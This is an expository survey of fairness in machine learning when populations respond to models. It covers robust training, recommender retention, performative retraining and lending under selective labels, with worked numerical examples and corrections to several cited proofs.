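Hashimoto and colleagues name two main limits of their method, one of which is that it can treat bad records as a minority group. Distributionally robust training gives more weight to records that fit poorly, because they may come from a neglected group, whereas classical robust statistics discards them as possible errors. At a radius of 361, three typing errors per thousand records are enough to make up the entire worst case. Someone could also submit such records deliberately to damage the model.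 Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist such records.

The other limit is that the method protects people with high losses, who may not be the groups that have suffered from discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. Peet-Pare and colleagues nevertheless test their version on credit data, and say their synthetic experiment represents situations such as admissions and hiring. The original warning still applies to a bank that must protect specific groups, because the later theorem is about convergence and does not connect high losses with those groups.

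Hashimoto and colleagues' aim also faces a moral objection. They base the aim on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group, and they acknowledge that it inherits the criticisms of that principle, including the charge that it is extremely averse to risk.

### Retention in recommender systems

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, newcomers arrive from each group at a constant rate. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) question this assumption in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. They simulate a platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, members of the first group have a 40 percent chance of receiving a recommendation, and members of the second have a 50 percent chance. Anyone who receives none leaves, and a new user replaces them. The new user's chance of belonging to a group equals that group's current share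 of users, since people tend to join platforms where others resemble them.

If the two chances stay fixed, the second group's average share rises to about 74 percent after 10 rounds and 96 percent after 30. If half of all newcomers came from each group instead, that share would level off at about 55 percent. Most of the imbalance in this example therefore comes from who joins, which a platform would miss if it tracked only who leaves. In a similar simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), one group falls from about half of the users to 8.9 percent.

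The people who supply content can leave too. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models a platform on which creators stay if they get attention, viewers stay if they are satisfied, and a larger pool of creators offers better content. A platform that always shows what viewers currently like best concentrates attention on a few groups of creators, and the other groups shrink. In one simulation, viewers eventually fared worse under this policy than under random recommendations.

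Kiyohara and colleagues find that spreading attention more evenly can rule out such lopsided outcomes when growth has diminishing returns. But when the effects are linear and growth improves every creator group's content equally, showing the current favorites is the best policy. They propose estimating how large each group would become under current satisfaction and attention, and choosing recommendations for those future sizes. In simulations, some using data from a real video platform, this method did better than both random recommendations and showing current favorites in several settings.

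De Pasquale and colleagues likewise argue that fairness can improve a platform's long-term performance, particularly if the platform pursues it over time rather than in every recommendation. But equal or proportional attention does not always keep people on a platform. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) study dating platforms, where users with few matches are the most likely to leave. Their method learns how each person's chance of staying depends on their number of matches, and prioritizes recommendations where a match would raise retention the most.

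In a simulation with 2,000 users, this method retained more people than a fairness method that gives each person attention in proportion to their chance of matching. It also retained more people than a method that maximizes matches, although it produced only about 70 percent as many matches. The fairness method gave some people more matches than they needed and others too few. In a second simulation, based on data from a Japanese dating platform where matches are rare, the fairness method and random recommendations both retained fewer users than simply maximizing matches.

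These results concern individuals, and a platform that maximizes total retention could still lose a small group. Suppose one more recommendation raises the chance of staying by 5 percentage points for a typical user and by 2 points for a member of a minority whose preferences the platform predicts poorly. The platform would keep giving the extra recommendations to typical users. To protect the minority, it would have to set a minimum retention rate for that group, which requires knowing who belongs to it.

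## Fairness requirements in a population that responds

A company that knows who belongs to each group can build a fairness requirement into training. Three requirements are common for yes-or-no predictions. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions to the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal error rates among people with the same outcome. For example, borrowers who repay must face the same chance of rejection in each group. Equality of predictive values requires a given prediction to be right equally often in each group. The last two requirements depend on outcomes, which may change once the company acts on the predictions.

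### Fairness measures before and after deployment

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes a hypothetical lender that uses a model to predict which applicants will become homeowners. Its loans help people buy homes. In group A, 80 percent of applicants have a high income, and in group B 60 percent do. Before the lender adopts the model, loan officers approve 80 percent of high-income applicants and 30 percent of low-income ones, regardless of group. Without a loan, 80 percent of high-income applicants and 30 percent of low-income ones become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises these figures to about 98 and 81 percent.

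The model predicts that high-income applicants will own a home and that low-income applicants won't. Of the low-income applicants, 70 percent get no loan and 30 percent get one, so the negative prediction is right with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.19 \approx 0.55.$$

This holds in both groups, and so does the figure for positive predictions (0.94), so the model satisfies equality of predictive values.

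Now suppose that loan officers use the predictions to find people in group B who need help, and approve 90 percent of the group's low-income applicants instead of 30 percent. The negative prediction is then right for only $0.1 \times 0.70 + 0.9 \times 0.19 \approx 0.24$ of those applicants.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative predictions that prove right | 55% | 55% | 24% |
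| Accuracy of the model | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Applicants who become homeowners | 84% | 75% | 87% |

The loans helped group B catch up in homeownership, and as a result the model now violates the fairness requirement it met in training. Its accuracy in group B has also dropped.

In a second example, the model ignores the applicants and predicts homeownership at random for about 31 percent of them. It is useless, but its error rates are the same in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. If loan officers then approve everyone in group B with a positive prediction, their approvals make the random predictions informative about who in that group becomes a homeowner. The false positive rate (the share of eventual non-owners who had a positive prediction) falls from 31 to 14 percent in group B but stays at 31 percent in group A.

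Demographic parity still holds after both changes, because it depends only on predictions and group membership. Mishler and Dalmasso prove this for any change in the lender's decisions, but they assume that the applicants stay the same. If applicants can change their features, demographic parity can fail too. In an example from Jin and colleagues, scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model accepts everyone above 0.5. Members of one group then raise their scores by 0.1, and members of the other by 0.05. The acceptance rates rise from 50 percent in both groups to 60 percent in the first and 55 percent in the second.

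Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring fairness against counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would happen under one fixed decision, such as no loan. Without loans, 70 percent of low-income applicants in each group would not become homeowners. This figure doesn't depend on whom the officers approve, so a measure based on it is the same before and after deployment. But nobody sees what an approved applicant would have done without the loan. The lender has to estimate it from similar applicants who got none, which works only if its records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

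### Loans that harm the borrower

A fairness requirement can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed this with a lending model in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Suppose that repayment adds 75 points, default subtracts 150, and rejection changes nothing. For an applicant who repays with probability $p$, the expected change from getting a loan is

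$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150,$$

which is negative when $p$ is below 2/3.

If the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, it breaks even at $p = 5/6$. Between 2/3 and 5/6, applicants gain from a loan on average while the lender loses a little. If a fairness requirement lowers the cutoff for a disadvantaged group to 0.75, an applicant at the cutoff has an expected gain of about 19 points, but at a cutoff of 0.5 the applicant has an expected loss of 37.5 points. Demographic parity fixes the number of approvals without regard to whether applicants at the cutoff are expected to gain or lose, so it can push the cutoff low enough to reduce the group's average score.

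Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, look for cases in which a fairer policy ends up better for both sides. They compare lending policies that give different weights to fairness, and evaluate each on the population as it would be after one round of lending. Lending more can be profitable even when the first loan only breaks even. Suppose an applicant has a break-even repayment chance of $\tfrac{5}{6}$, and repaying the first loan raises the chance of repaying the next one to 0.9. The next loan then earns $0.9 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ on average. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the lender refuses the second and loses nothing more. Making the first loan therefore earns the lender an average of $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.4 \approx 0.33$ in the next round, compared with nothing after a rejection.

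Valdrighi and colleagues prove that whenever acceptance at the break-even point has this advantage for the disadvantaged group, any policy that gives fairness little or no weight has a fairer alternative that is at least as good for both sides after deployment and better for one. In the proof, fairness means lowering the rejection rate of the group that is rejected more often. If fairness instead means equal rejection rates, the result needs further conditions, because the lender can also comply by rejecting more people in the advantaged group.

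They tested both definitions in a simulation with American credit scores, in which 88 percent of applicants were white and 12 percent Black. Repayment added 75 points, default subtracted 150 and rejection subtracted 50. Under the first definition, the lender did best in the next round when it lowered the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580. Equal rejection rates also led it to raise the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to 700. The losses outweighed the gains, so the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

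The comparison counts the lender's losses only in the second round. Lending just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing in the first round, but a cutoff 75 points lower may cost a good deal, so counting both rounds would probably favor a smaller reduction.

The lender's loss can also fall because borrowers are worse off. In another simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise, and the lender's loss counted both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Lending to more low-scoring Black applicants led to more defaults, which lowered their scores and their ability to repay. The lender then rejected more of them, and its accuracy rose because it was more often right to reject them.

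### A stable point that favors one group

Retraining can favor one group even when nobody leaves and both groups start out equally qualified. In an example from Jin and colleagues, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people whose original score is at least 0.5 are qualified. Group A has 70 percent of the population and group B has 30 percent. When a company sets a cutoff $\theta$, members of A raise their scores by $0.2\,\theta$ and members of B by only $0.01\,\theta$. These increases don't change who is qualified.

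The most accurate cutoff is the one that suits the larger group, which is $0.5 + 0.2\,\theta$ after the response to $\theta$. Retraining from 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.62, 0.624 and so on, and settles where

$$\theta = 0.5 + 0.2\,\theta, \qquad \theta = 0.625.$$

This cutoff is 100 percent accurate for group A. In group B it rejects everyone with an original score below about 0.619, so its accuracy is 88 percent. The only errors there are that it rejects 24 percent of the group's qualified members.

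A cutoff of 0.559 would give both groups an accuracy of 94.7 percent, but it would lower overall accuracy from 96.4 to 94.7 percent. It would still treat the groups differently, because its errors would be accepting unqualified people in group A and rejecting qualified people in group B. Ordinary retraining would also move the cutoff back to 0.625, so the company has to include fairness in every round of retraining.

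### Three fairness terms

Jin and colleagues propose three ways to do this. Let $p_s$ be group $s$'s share of the newest data, $R_s(\theta)$ the group's average loss, and $\lambda$ the strength of the fairness term.

The group penalty adds the square of each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_s p_s\left[R_s(\theta) + \lambda R_s(\theta)^2\right].$$

The sample penalty squares the loss of each record instead, so the company doesn't need to know anyone's group:

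$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(z;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell(z;\theta)^2\right].$$

Reweighting multiplies each group's loss by a weight that depends on how badly the previous model served the group:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_s q_s R_s(\theta), \qquad q_s \propto p_s\left[1 + \lambda R_s(\theta_{\text{previous}})\right].$$

In the earlier example, where 70 percent of records equal 1 and 30 percent equal 0, ordinary training gives $\theta = 0.7$. Adding the group penalty with $\lambda = 1$ gives about 0.626. The group loss gap falls from 0.40 to 0.25, while the average loss rises only from 0.210 to 0.216. The sample penalty gives the same result here because all members of a group have the same loss. When losses vary within groups, the sample penalty also gives extra weight to individuals with high loss in a group whose average loss is low. Reweighting reaches 0.626 with $\lambda = 2$.

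A stronger penalty doesn't close the gap completely. As $\lambda$ grows, the model approaches 0.57, which minimizes the average squared group loss, and the gap approaches 0.14. The larger group still counts for more in that average. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the loss. If a company measures loss in cents instead of dollars, the same $\lambda$ has 100 times the effect, so a value that works for one task is little help in choosing one for another.

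Like robust training, the penalties help whichever group has the higher loss, which may be the majority. Suppose the majority's records still average 1 but have a variance of 2, while the minority's all equal 0. At $\theta = 0.7$, the majority's loss is 2.09 and the minority's is 0.49. With $\lambda = 1$, the group penalty moves $\theta$ to 0.83, which narrows the gap mostly by raising the minority's loss to 0.69, while the majority's falls only to 2.03.

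### When fair retraining settles

Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with either penalty converges to a single fair stable point if

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\tilde\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1, \qquad \tilde\beta = (1 + 2\lambda\,\ell_{\max})\,\beta,$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. Without a penalty ($\lambda = 0$), this is the condition that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj found for populations that respond slowly, and $\varepsilon$ again limits the effect of both the model and the previous data. A stronger penalty makes the condition harder to meet. With $\beta = \gamma$ and $\ell_{\max} = 1$, the guarantee covers sensitivities up to 1/2 without a penalty and up to 1/4 with $\lambda = 1$.

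The second limit should be lower. The slope of the square of a loss is twice the loss times the slope of the loss. Both factors change with the model, but the proof includes only the change in the slope. For squared error, the 2 in the formula must be 6, which reduces the limit at $\lambda = 1$ from 1/4 to 1/8.

Jin and colleagues also prove that, with the group penalty, the gap at the fair stable point never grows as $\lambda$ increases. The theorem covers two groups whose records stay the same while their shares change. It assumes that the larger group has the lower loss in every round and that a model with a larger loss gap always leads to more unequal shares in the next round.

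The argument follows the retention loop. With the shares held fixed, a stronger penalty narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged. A smaller gap makes the next round's shares more equal, and more equal shares lead to a model with a smaller gap. Jin and colleagues consider the assumption natural for recommendation and recognition systems, but it fails when the majority is harder to predict, as in the example with a variance of 2. The theorem also doesn't cover people changing their features, which caused the unequal accuracy in the example with cutoffs.

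"Never grows" allows for no improvement at all, as another of the paper's examples shows. Again 70 percent of records equal 1 and 30 percent equal 0, and in each round the larger group's share rises by a tenth of the group loss gap. Under ordinary retraining, its share goes from 70 to 74, 79, 85 and 91 percent, and after the fifth round the smaller group has almost disappeared. The group penalty reduces the first increase from 4 percentage points to 2.5 at $\lambda = 1$, and to no less than 1.4 at any strength. Some gap remains as long as the groups are unequal, so the smaller group still vanishes, but more slowly. The convergence condition fails here because each round's shares carry over fully to the next, which makes $\varepsilon$ at least 1.

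### Two counterexamples, recalculated

Jin and colleagues introduce their own terms because, they argue, two existing methods can prevent retraining from settling. One is a penalty on the variance of the group losses. In their example, two equally large groups have fixed records. Every member of one group has feature $x = 1$ and outcome $y = -1$, and every member of the other has $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. The model predicts $\theta x$. With squared error and a penalty of strength 0.6, the objective is

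$$1 - \theta + 7.9\,\theta^2 - 5.4\,\theta^3 + 1.35\,\theta^4.$$

The objective's second derivative is $15.8 - 32.4\,\theta + 16.2\,\theta^2$. This equals $-0.4$ at $\theta = 1$, so the objective is not convex, and Jin and colleagues conclude that retraining fails.

This doesn't follow. Without convexity the theorem no longer guarantees convergence, but retraining may still converge, and here it does. The first derivative, $-1 + 15.8\,\theta - 16.2\,\theta^2 + 5.4\,\theta^3$, is zero only at $\theta \approx 0.068$, so the objective has a single minimum. Because the data are the same in every round, retraining reaches that minimum immediately and stays there. A simulation in the paper's appendix provides better evidence. In it, the groups' shares respond to the model, and retraining with the variance penalty does not settle.

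The other method is robust retraining with a chi-square set, which Hashimoto and colleagues used to protect groups without using group labels. Here each record is 1 in group A and $-1$ in group B, and A's share of the population is $(1+\theta)/2$. A's share starts at 40 percent, so $\theta = -0.2$. The set's radius is 1/6, so the worst case can raise A's share to 60 percent.

At $\theta = -0.2$, group A has the higher loss, so the worst-case distribution is 60 percent A. Jin and colleagues fit the next model to that distribution and get $\theta = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A's share then rises to 60 percent, B has the higher loss, and the next fit is $-0.2$. The model alternates between these two values forever.

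But this procedure takes the same shortcut as Peet-Pare and colleagues' printed proof, fitting each model to the previous model's worst case instead of minimizing its own. If the worst case gives group A a weight of $q$, the loss is

$$q(1-\theta)^2 + (1-q)(1+\theta)^2 = 1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta(1-2q).$$

The set includes $q = 1/2$, so every model has a worst-case loss of at least $1 + \theta^2$. At $\theta = 0$ the loss is 1 for every $q$, so $\theta = 0$ is the robust choice. Deploying it makes the groups equally large, and the robust choice is then 0 again. Robust retraining therefore reaches a stable point with equal losses in one round. Ordinary retraining would have stayed at $-0.2$, because in this population every model is the best fit to the data that its deployment produces.

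Reweighting, the third of the proposed terms, has the flaw that the example illustrates, because its weights depend on the previous model's losses. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one whose records are always 1 and one whose records are always 0, and $\lambda = 5$. Starting from $\theta = 0.6$, reweighting gives successive values of 0.39, 0.62, 0.37 and 0.64, and $\theta$ ends up alternating between about 0.28 and 0.72. Jin and colleagues' convergence theorem also covers reweighting, with $1 + \lambda\,\ell_{\max}$ in place of $1 + 2\lambda\,\ell_{\max}$, and implies convergence here because nobody responds and $\varepsilon = 0$. The proof doesn't account for the alternation because it treats the weights as constants.

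In this example, reweighting settles at 0.5 when $\lambda$ is below 4. A company that wants a larger $\lambda$ can either move its model half the distance to each new fit or use the group penalty, which goes directly to 0.5 because it uses the losses of the model being chosen.

### Synthetic, credit and image tests

Jin and colleagues tested all three terms on synthetic and real data, simulating people's responses in both cases. The synthetic test had 10,000 records in two groups, with 30 and 70 percent of the population and average values of 0.3 and 0.7. A group's next share depended about equally on its present share and on how its loss compared with the other group's, and it could not fall below about 2 percent. Over 30 rounds, ordinary retraining produced the largest loss gap and the most unequal shares. Each fairness term reduced both, more so at $\lambda = 0.7$ than at 0.3, and reweighting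 appeared to work best. The pattern was the same with three groups.

The credit test used the public dataset from Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, split into two groups by age. Applicants could leave or shift some of their features to look less risky. The theorem about the gap doesn't cover this test because it allows only the shares to change. All three terms narrowed the gap at strengths of 1 and 5, and the sample penalty seemed the most effective. The results were similar when some applicants responded late.

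The third test used 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. The model was a small neural network, which the convergence theorem does not cover. The gap again shrank as $\lambda$ grew, but at $\lambda = 0.3$ both the group penalty and reweighting became unstable. The delay in the weights may have contributed to the instability of reweighting, but it cannot explain that of the group penalty.

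In the synthetic and image tests, the simulated users leave exactly when their group's relative loss rises, which the terms are designed to prevent. The tests show that the terms work when the retention loop operates as assumed, but not how strong that loop is among real users.

### Steering groups toward equal outcomes

People's responses to a model can make fairness harder to achieve, but Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that an institution can also use those responses to satisfy fairness requirements that are incompatible in a fixed population.

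The conflict comes from theorems by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose that a hiring test passes 80 percent of productive workers and 20 percent of unproductive ones in both groups, so the error rates are equal. If half of one group is productive, 80 percent of those who pass are productive. If only a fifth of the other group is productive, the figure is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 50 \text{ percent}.$$

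A hiring rule can have equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same share of productive workers. A firm can influence that share because workers train in response to its hiring rule, but researchers usually treat the share as given.

Somerstep and colleagues first show that it may be impossible to equalize error rates and close a skill gap at the same time. Suppose a firm hires everyone whose test score is above a cutoff, and one group starts with lower skills or pays more for training. To equalize error rates, the firm must use the same cutoff for both groups. Both groups then get the same reward for training, so the disadvantaged group remains behind. Closing the skill gap would require different cutoffs for the two groups, which would make the error rates unequal.

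A firm that scores several skills has more freedom. In the second model, workers improve a trainable skill by an amount equal to its weight in the hiring score divided by their cost of training. If training costs one group twice as much, the firm can give the skill twice the weight for that group, and both groups improve equally. It can then adjust the weights on skills that workers cannot change, which affects error rates but not the incentive to train. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, with enough skills of each kind, many such policies equalize productivity, hiring rates, error rates and predictive values at once. The proof assumes normally distributed skills, a training cost that grows with the square of the effort, and groups that differ in initial skill or in training cost, but not both.

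They also give an algorithm for finding these policies and test it on simulated workers who differ in both respects. The algorithm came close to satisfying every requirement on the training data, but sampling error left small violations among new workers. The simulated firm knows exactly how workers respond to any policy, and the algorithm needs a separate method to find the best policy under that response. The guarantee applies only after the population has finished responding, which may take a generation of workers, so it does not cover hiring decisions made before then.

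### Equal decisions with unequal consequences

Somerstep and colleagues suggest that their approach could help where the law forbids unequal treatment, such as when recruiting more women to technical jobs. But the firm in their model uses different weights for each group, so two workers with identical skills can get different scores. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) argue that this kind of reform implicitly relies on treating groups differently, and they work out when that is unavoidable.

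In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as reporting income truthfully. Compliance has a personal cost $c$, which varies from person to person. A favorable decision is worth $r$, called the stakes. If the classifier favors a share TPR of those who comply and a share FPR of those who don't, a person complies when

$$c \le r\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

An institution can always equalize error rates between groups by adding randomness to its decisions, and then choose stakes for each group that make compliance equally common. This gives the groups equal error rates and equal predictive values.

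Suppose the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups, and the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. With stakes of 1.67 for everyone, people comply if their cost is at most 1, which is 84 percent of X and 50 percent of Y. Favorable decisions are then correct 95 percent of the time in X but 80 percent of the time in Y. Doubling the stakes for Y raises its compliance to 84 percent and makes the predictive values equal, but it also makes the same decision worth twice as much to a member of Y as to a member of X. Penn and Patty point out that income-scaled fines and means-tested benefits already work this way.

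Unequal stakes are necessary in this example because a smaller share of group Y than of group X has a compliance cost below any given level. They would not be necessary if X's costs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 and Y's stayed the same. Then 84 percent of each group would have a cost below 2, and stakes of 3.33 for everyone would bring compliance in both groups to 84 percent and meet all the requirements.

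Equal stakes can also equalize the groups by reducing compliance in both. If Y's costs have a mean of $-1$ instead, the two groups have the same share of compliers only when the cutoff for complying is a cost of $-2$, so the institution has to set negative stakes, which penalize compliance. Without classification, 50 percent of X and 84 percent of Y would have complied. Under the policy that satisfies equal error rates, equal predictive values and equal stakes, 16 percent of each group complies.

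## Training when outcomes are seen only for accepted people

A lender has features for every applicant but outcomes, or labels, only for those it accepted. Researchers call these selective labels. They also arise when a judge releases only some defendants before trial, or when doctors order a definitive test for only some patients.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyzes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 percent, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 61 percent, if all of them would have defaulted. Collecting more records under the same acceptance rule would not narrow this range, because the bank would keep rejecting the same kinds of people.

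### Learning from accepted applicants alone

The simplest approach is to train only on accepted applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can be harmless. If a bank decides from recorded features alone, its decision adds no information about repayment beyond those features, and a logistic regression of the right form needs no correction. Problems arise when loan officers use information that isn't in the records, or when the model has the wrong form.

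An example from Valdrighi and colleagues, who added selective labels to the standard framework, shows how large the error can be even if nobody responds to the model. Each applicant has a single feature $x$, which is $-1$ for 90 percent of them and 1 for the other 10 percent. All of them would repay. The model predicts repayment with probability

$$\sigma(\theta x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}},$$

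where $\theta$ lies between 0 and some limit $B$, and the bank accepts everyone whose score $\theta x$ is at least 0. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

If the bank saw everyone's outcomes, the average loss would be $0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta})$. This rises with $\theta$ over the whole range, so the best fit is $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a 50 percent chance. But if the bank starts with a positive $\theta$, it rejects everyone with $x=-1$ and sees only people with $x=1$, who all repay. The loss on these people is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ grows, so retraining moves $\theta$ to $B$ and keeps it there. If $B = 5$, the bank sees an average loss of 0.007, but the average over all applicants is 4.5. At $\theta = 0$ it would be 0.69. The bank also turns away 90 percent of its applicants,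 all of whom would have repaid.

The error arises because the model has only one parameter, so evidence that people with $x=1$ repay also counts as evidence that people with $x=-1$ default. A model with a separate parameter for each type would not make this mistake, but it would have no evidence about the rejected type. The error also depends on the starting point, since a bank that began at $\theta = 0$ would accept everyone, see every outcome and stay at 0.

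### Counting rejections as bad outcomes

Fraud teams often record everyone they reject as a fraudster. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested this practice on more than 500,000 real online applications to open a bank account, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. They trained a model, applied it to later months, labeled every flagged application fraudulent and added these records to the training data. They repeated this until they had four successive models. In each round, they set the cutoff so that the model appeared to flag 5 percent of honest applicants.

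If a bank labels every flagged application as fraud, most of those labels can be wrong when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent. A model that flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest ones flags 495 people wrongly and at most 100 correctly, so at least 83 percent of the flagged applications are falsely labeled. The bank then uses these labels to train and test the next model, so flagging similar honest people again does not count as an error.

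In the last round of the experiment, the model still appeared to flag 5 percent of honest applicants. According to the true labels, the share of honest older applicants it flagged had risen from 8 to 30 percent, and the gap between older and younger applicants had widened. Pombal and colleagues tried a separate cutoff for each age group, chosen to equalize the groups' false positive rates, but the gap still tended to grow because the cutoffs relied on the same false labels. Dropping the oldest training records brought the apparent error rate closer to the true one but widened the gap between the groups.

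Using the same data, Pombal and colleagues separately tested what happens when fraudsters adapt. They assigned applicants to two artificial groups and added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group. After training, fraudsters in that group changed their behavior, which made the two features useless. The best of the 50 models then became less accurate and less fair. These models did worse than models trained without the two features because they had relied on them and made less use of other signs of fraud. Since the study tested adaptation and false labels separately, it doesn't show how the two problems combine.

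Lenders can also estimate what rejected applicants would have done, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a cautious version that adds rejected applicants to the training data only if they are neither too similar to accepted applicants nor too different from them, and if the model predicts their outcomes with confidence. They concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a credit model. More fundamentally, *The price of a weak shadow variable* argues that the German bank's data do not identify the error that reject inference is meant to correct. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which such methods raised accuracy over repeated retraining while recall, the share of true cases that a model finds, collapsed.

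### Retraining with bounds on the missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues avoid guessing a single outcome for each rejected person. Their method, robust repeated risk minimization, has four steps:

1. Deploy the current model, and record everyone's features and the outcomes of those it accepts.
2. For each rejected person, set a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the chance of a good outcome.
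3. Use the ordinary loss for accepted people and a worst-case loss for rejected ones.
4. Fit the next model to the average of these losses, and repeat.

Let $\ell_1$ be the model's loss on a person if the outcome is good, $\ell_0$ the loss if it is bad, and $\Delta = \ell_1 - \ell_0$. If the chance of a good outcome is $\alpha$, the expected loss is $\ell_0 + \alpha\Delta$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$, so the worst case is always at $l$ or $u$. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the higher of these two values with a smooth formula that is never below it:

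$$\ell_0 + \log\!\left(e^{l\Delta} + e^{u\Delta}\right).$$

It exceeds the true worst case by at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. When $l = u$, the excess is the same for every model, so it does not affect the fit.

The bounds $l = 0$ and $u = 1$ are always valid. In the example with two types of applicants, they lead to $\theta = \log(10/9) \approx 0.105$ instead of $B$. The average loss over all applicants is then 0.737, close to the lowest possible value of 0.693. But $\theta$ is positive, so the bank still rejects the 90 percent of applicants with $x = -1$. A model with nearly the same parameters and loss could make the opposite decision about them.

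Past acceptances can tighten the bounds. Suppose the chance of repayment changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two people's features. If accepted people with features $x'$ repay with probability $\alpha(x')$, then a rejected person with features $x$ must satisfy

$$\alpha(x') - L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \ \le\ \alpha(x)\ \le\ \alpha(x') + L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The bank gets such a range from every accepted person and uses the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. For example, if 80 percent of borrowers with a credit score of 60 repay and $L$ is 0.02 per point, between 60 and 100 percent of applicants with a score of 50 would repay. For a score of 20, the same data are consistent with any repayment rate from 0 to 100 percent.

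In the two-type example, the types are 2 apart and the accepted type always repays, so with $L = 0.15$ the rejected type must repay at least 70 percent of the time. The robust fit is then $\theta = 0$, so the bank accepts everyone and sees every outcome. Any $L$ below about 0.44 gives the same result.

For applicants with the same features, the bounds can only get tighter as the bank accepts more of them, provided that their chance of repayment stays the same. If the model affects repayment, an extended version of the method widens the bounds in proportion to the distance between the current model and the one in use when the bank collected its data.

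### The distance guarantee

Let $\kappa$ (kappa) be the largest possible distance between the next model under the robust method and the next model with all outcomes known. For logistic regression, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

$$\kappa \le \frac{R}{\gamma}\,\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\big[(1-O)(u-l)\big],$$

where $R$ is the largest size of a person's features, $\gamma$ is the strong convexity constant, and $O$ is 1 for accepted people and 0 for rejected ones. The distance is therefore small if the bank rejects few people or has narrow bounds for those it rejects.

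Suppose that retraining with all outcomes would satisfy the convergence theorem, so that each round multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\eta = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$. The robust models then end up within

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}$$

of the stable point that full data would give. With $\kappa = 0.1$, this limit is 0.2 if $\eta = 0.5$ and 1 if $\eta = 0.9$.

Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the robust models converge. The bounds can change abruptly between similar applicants, so the worst-case loss may lack the smoothness that the convergence theorem requires. The models could keep moving indefinitely within the guaranteed distance, which can also be too large to be useful. In the two-type example with $B=5$ and bounds of 0 and 1, the formula limits the one-step error to about 135, although $\theta$ can only range from 0 to 5 and the actual error is 0.105.

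### The fair-lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated applicants a round for 400 rounds. They again used American credit scores for Black and white applicants. A logistic regression predicted repayment from score and race, and the lender accepted everyone with a predicted chance of at least 50 percent. Each applicant's score then changed by

$$50\,(\alpha - 0.5)\,\hat p,$$

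where $\alpha$ is the true chance of repayment and $\hat p$ the predicted one. An applicant with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\hat p = 0.8$ gained 16 points, while one with $\alpha = 0.3$ and the same prediction lost 8. Training also penalized differences between the groups' average model scores, which requires no outcomes.

The comparison included a lender that saw every outcome and four others that did not:

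- The first trained only on the applicants accepted in the latest round.
- The second trained on the accepted applicants from the last three rounds.
- The third repeatedly filled in the missing outcomes with its own predictions.
- The fourth, a doubly robust estimator, combined predicted outcomes with extra weight for accepted people who had been unlikely to be accepted.

The robust method came close to the fully informed lender in both loss and the gap between the groups, and its models were the closest to the stable point. Using three rounds of accepted applicants instead of one made almost no difference, because all three rounds lacked the same kinds of people. The doubly robust estimator diverged because it requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance, and a fixed cutoff gives many kinds no chance. When applicants responded more strongly, the lender that filled in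 missing outcomes also matched the fully informed one, although its models were further from the stable point.

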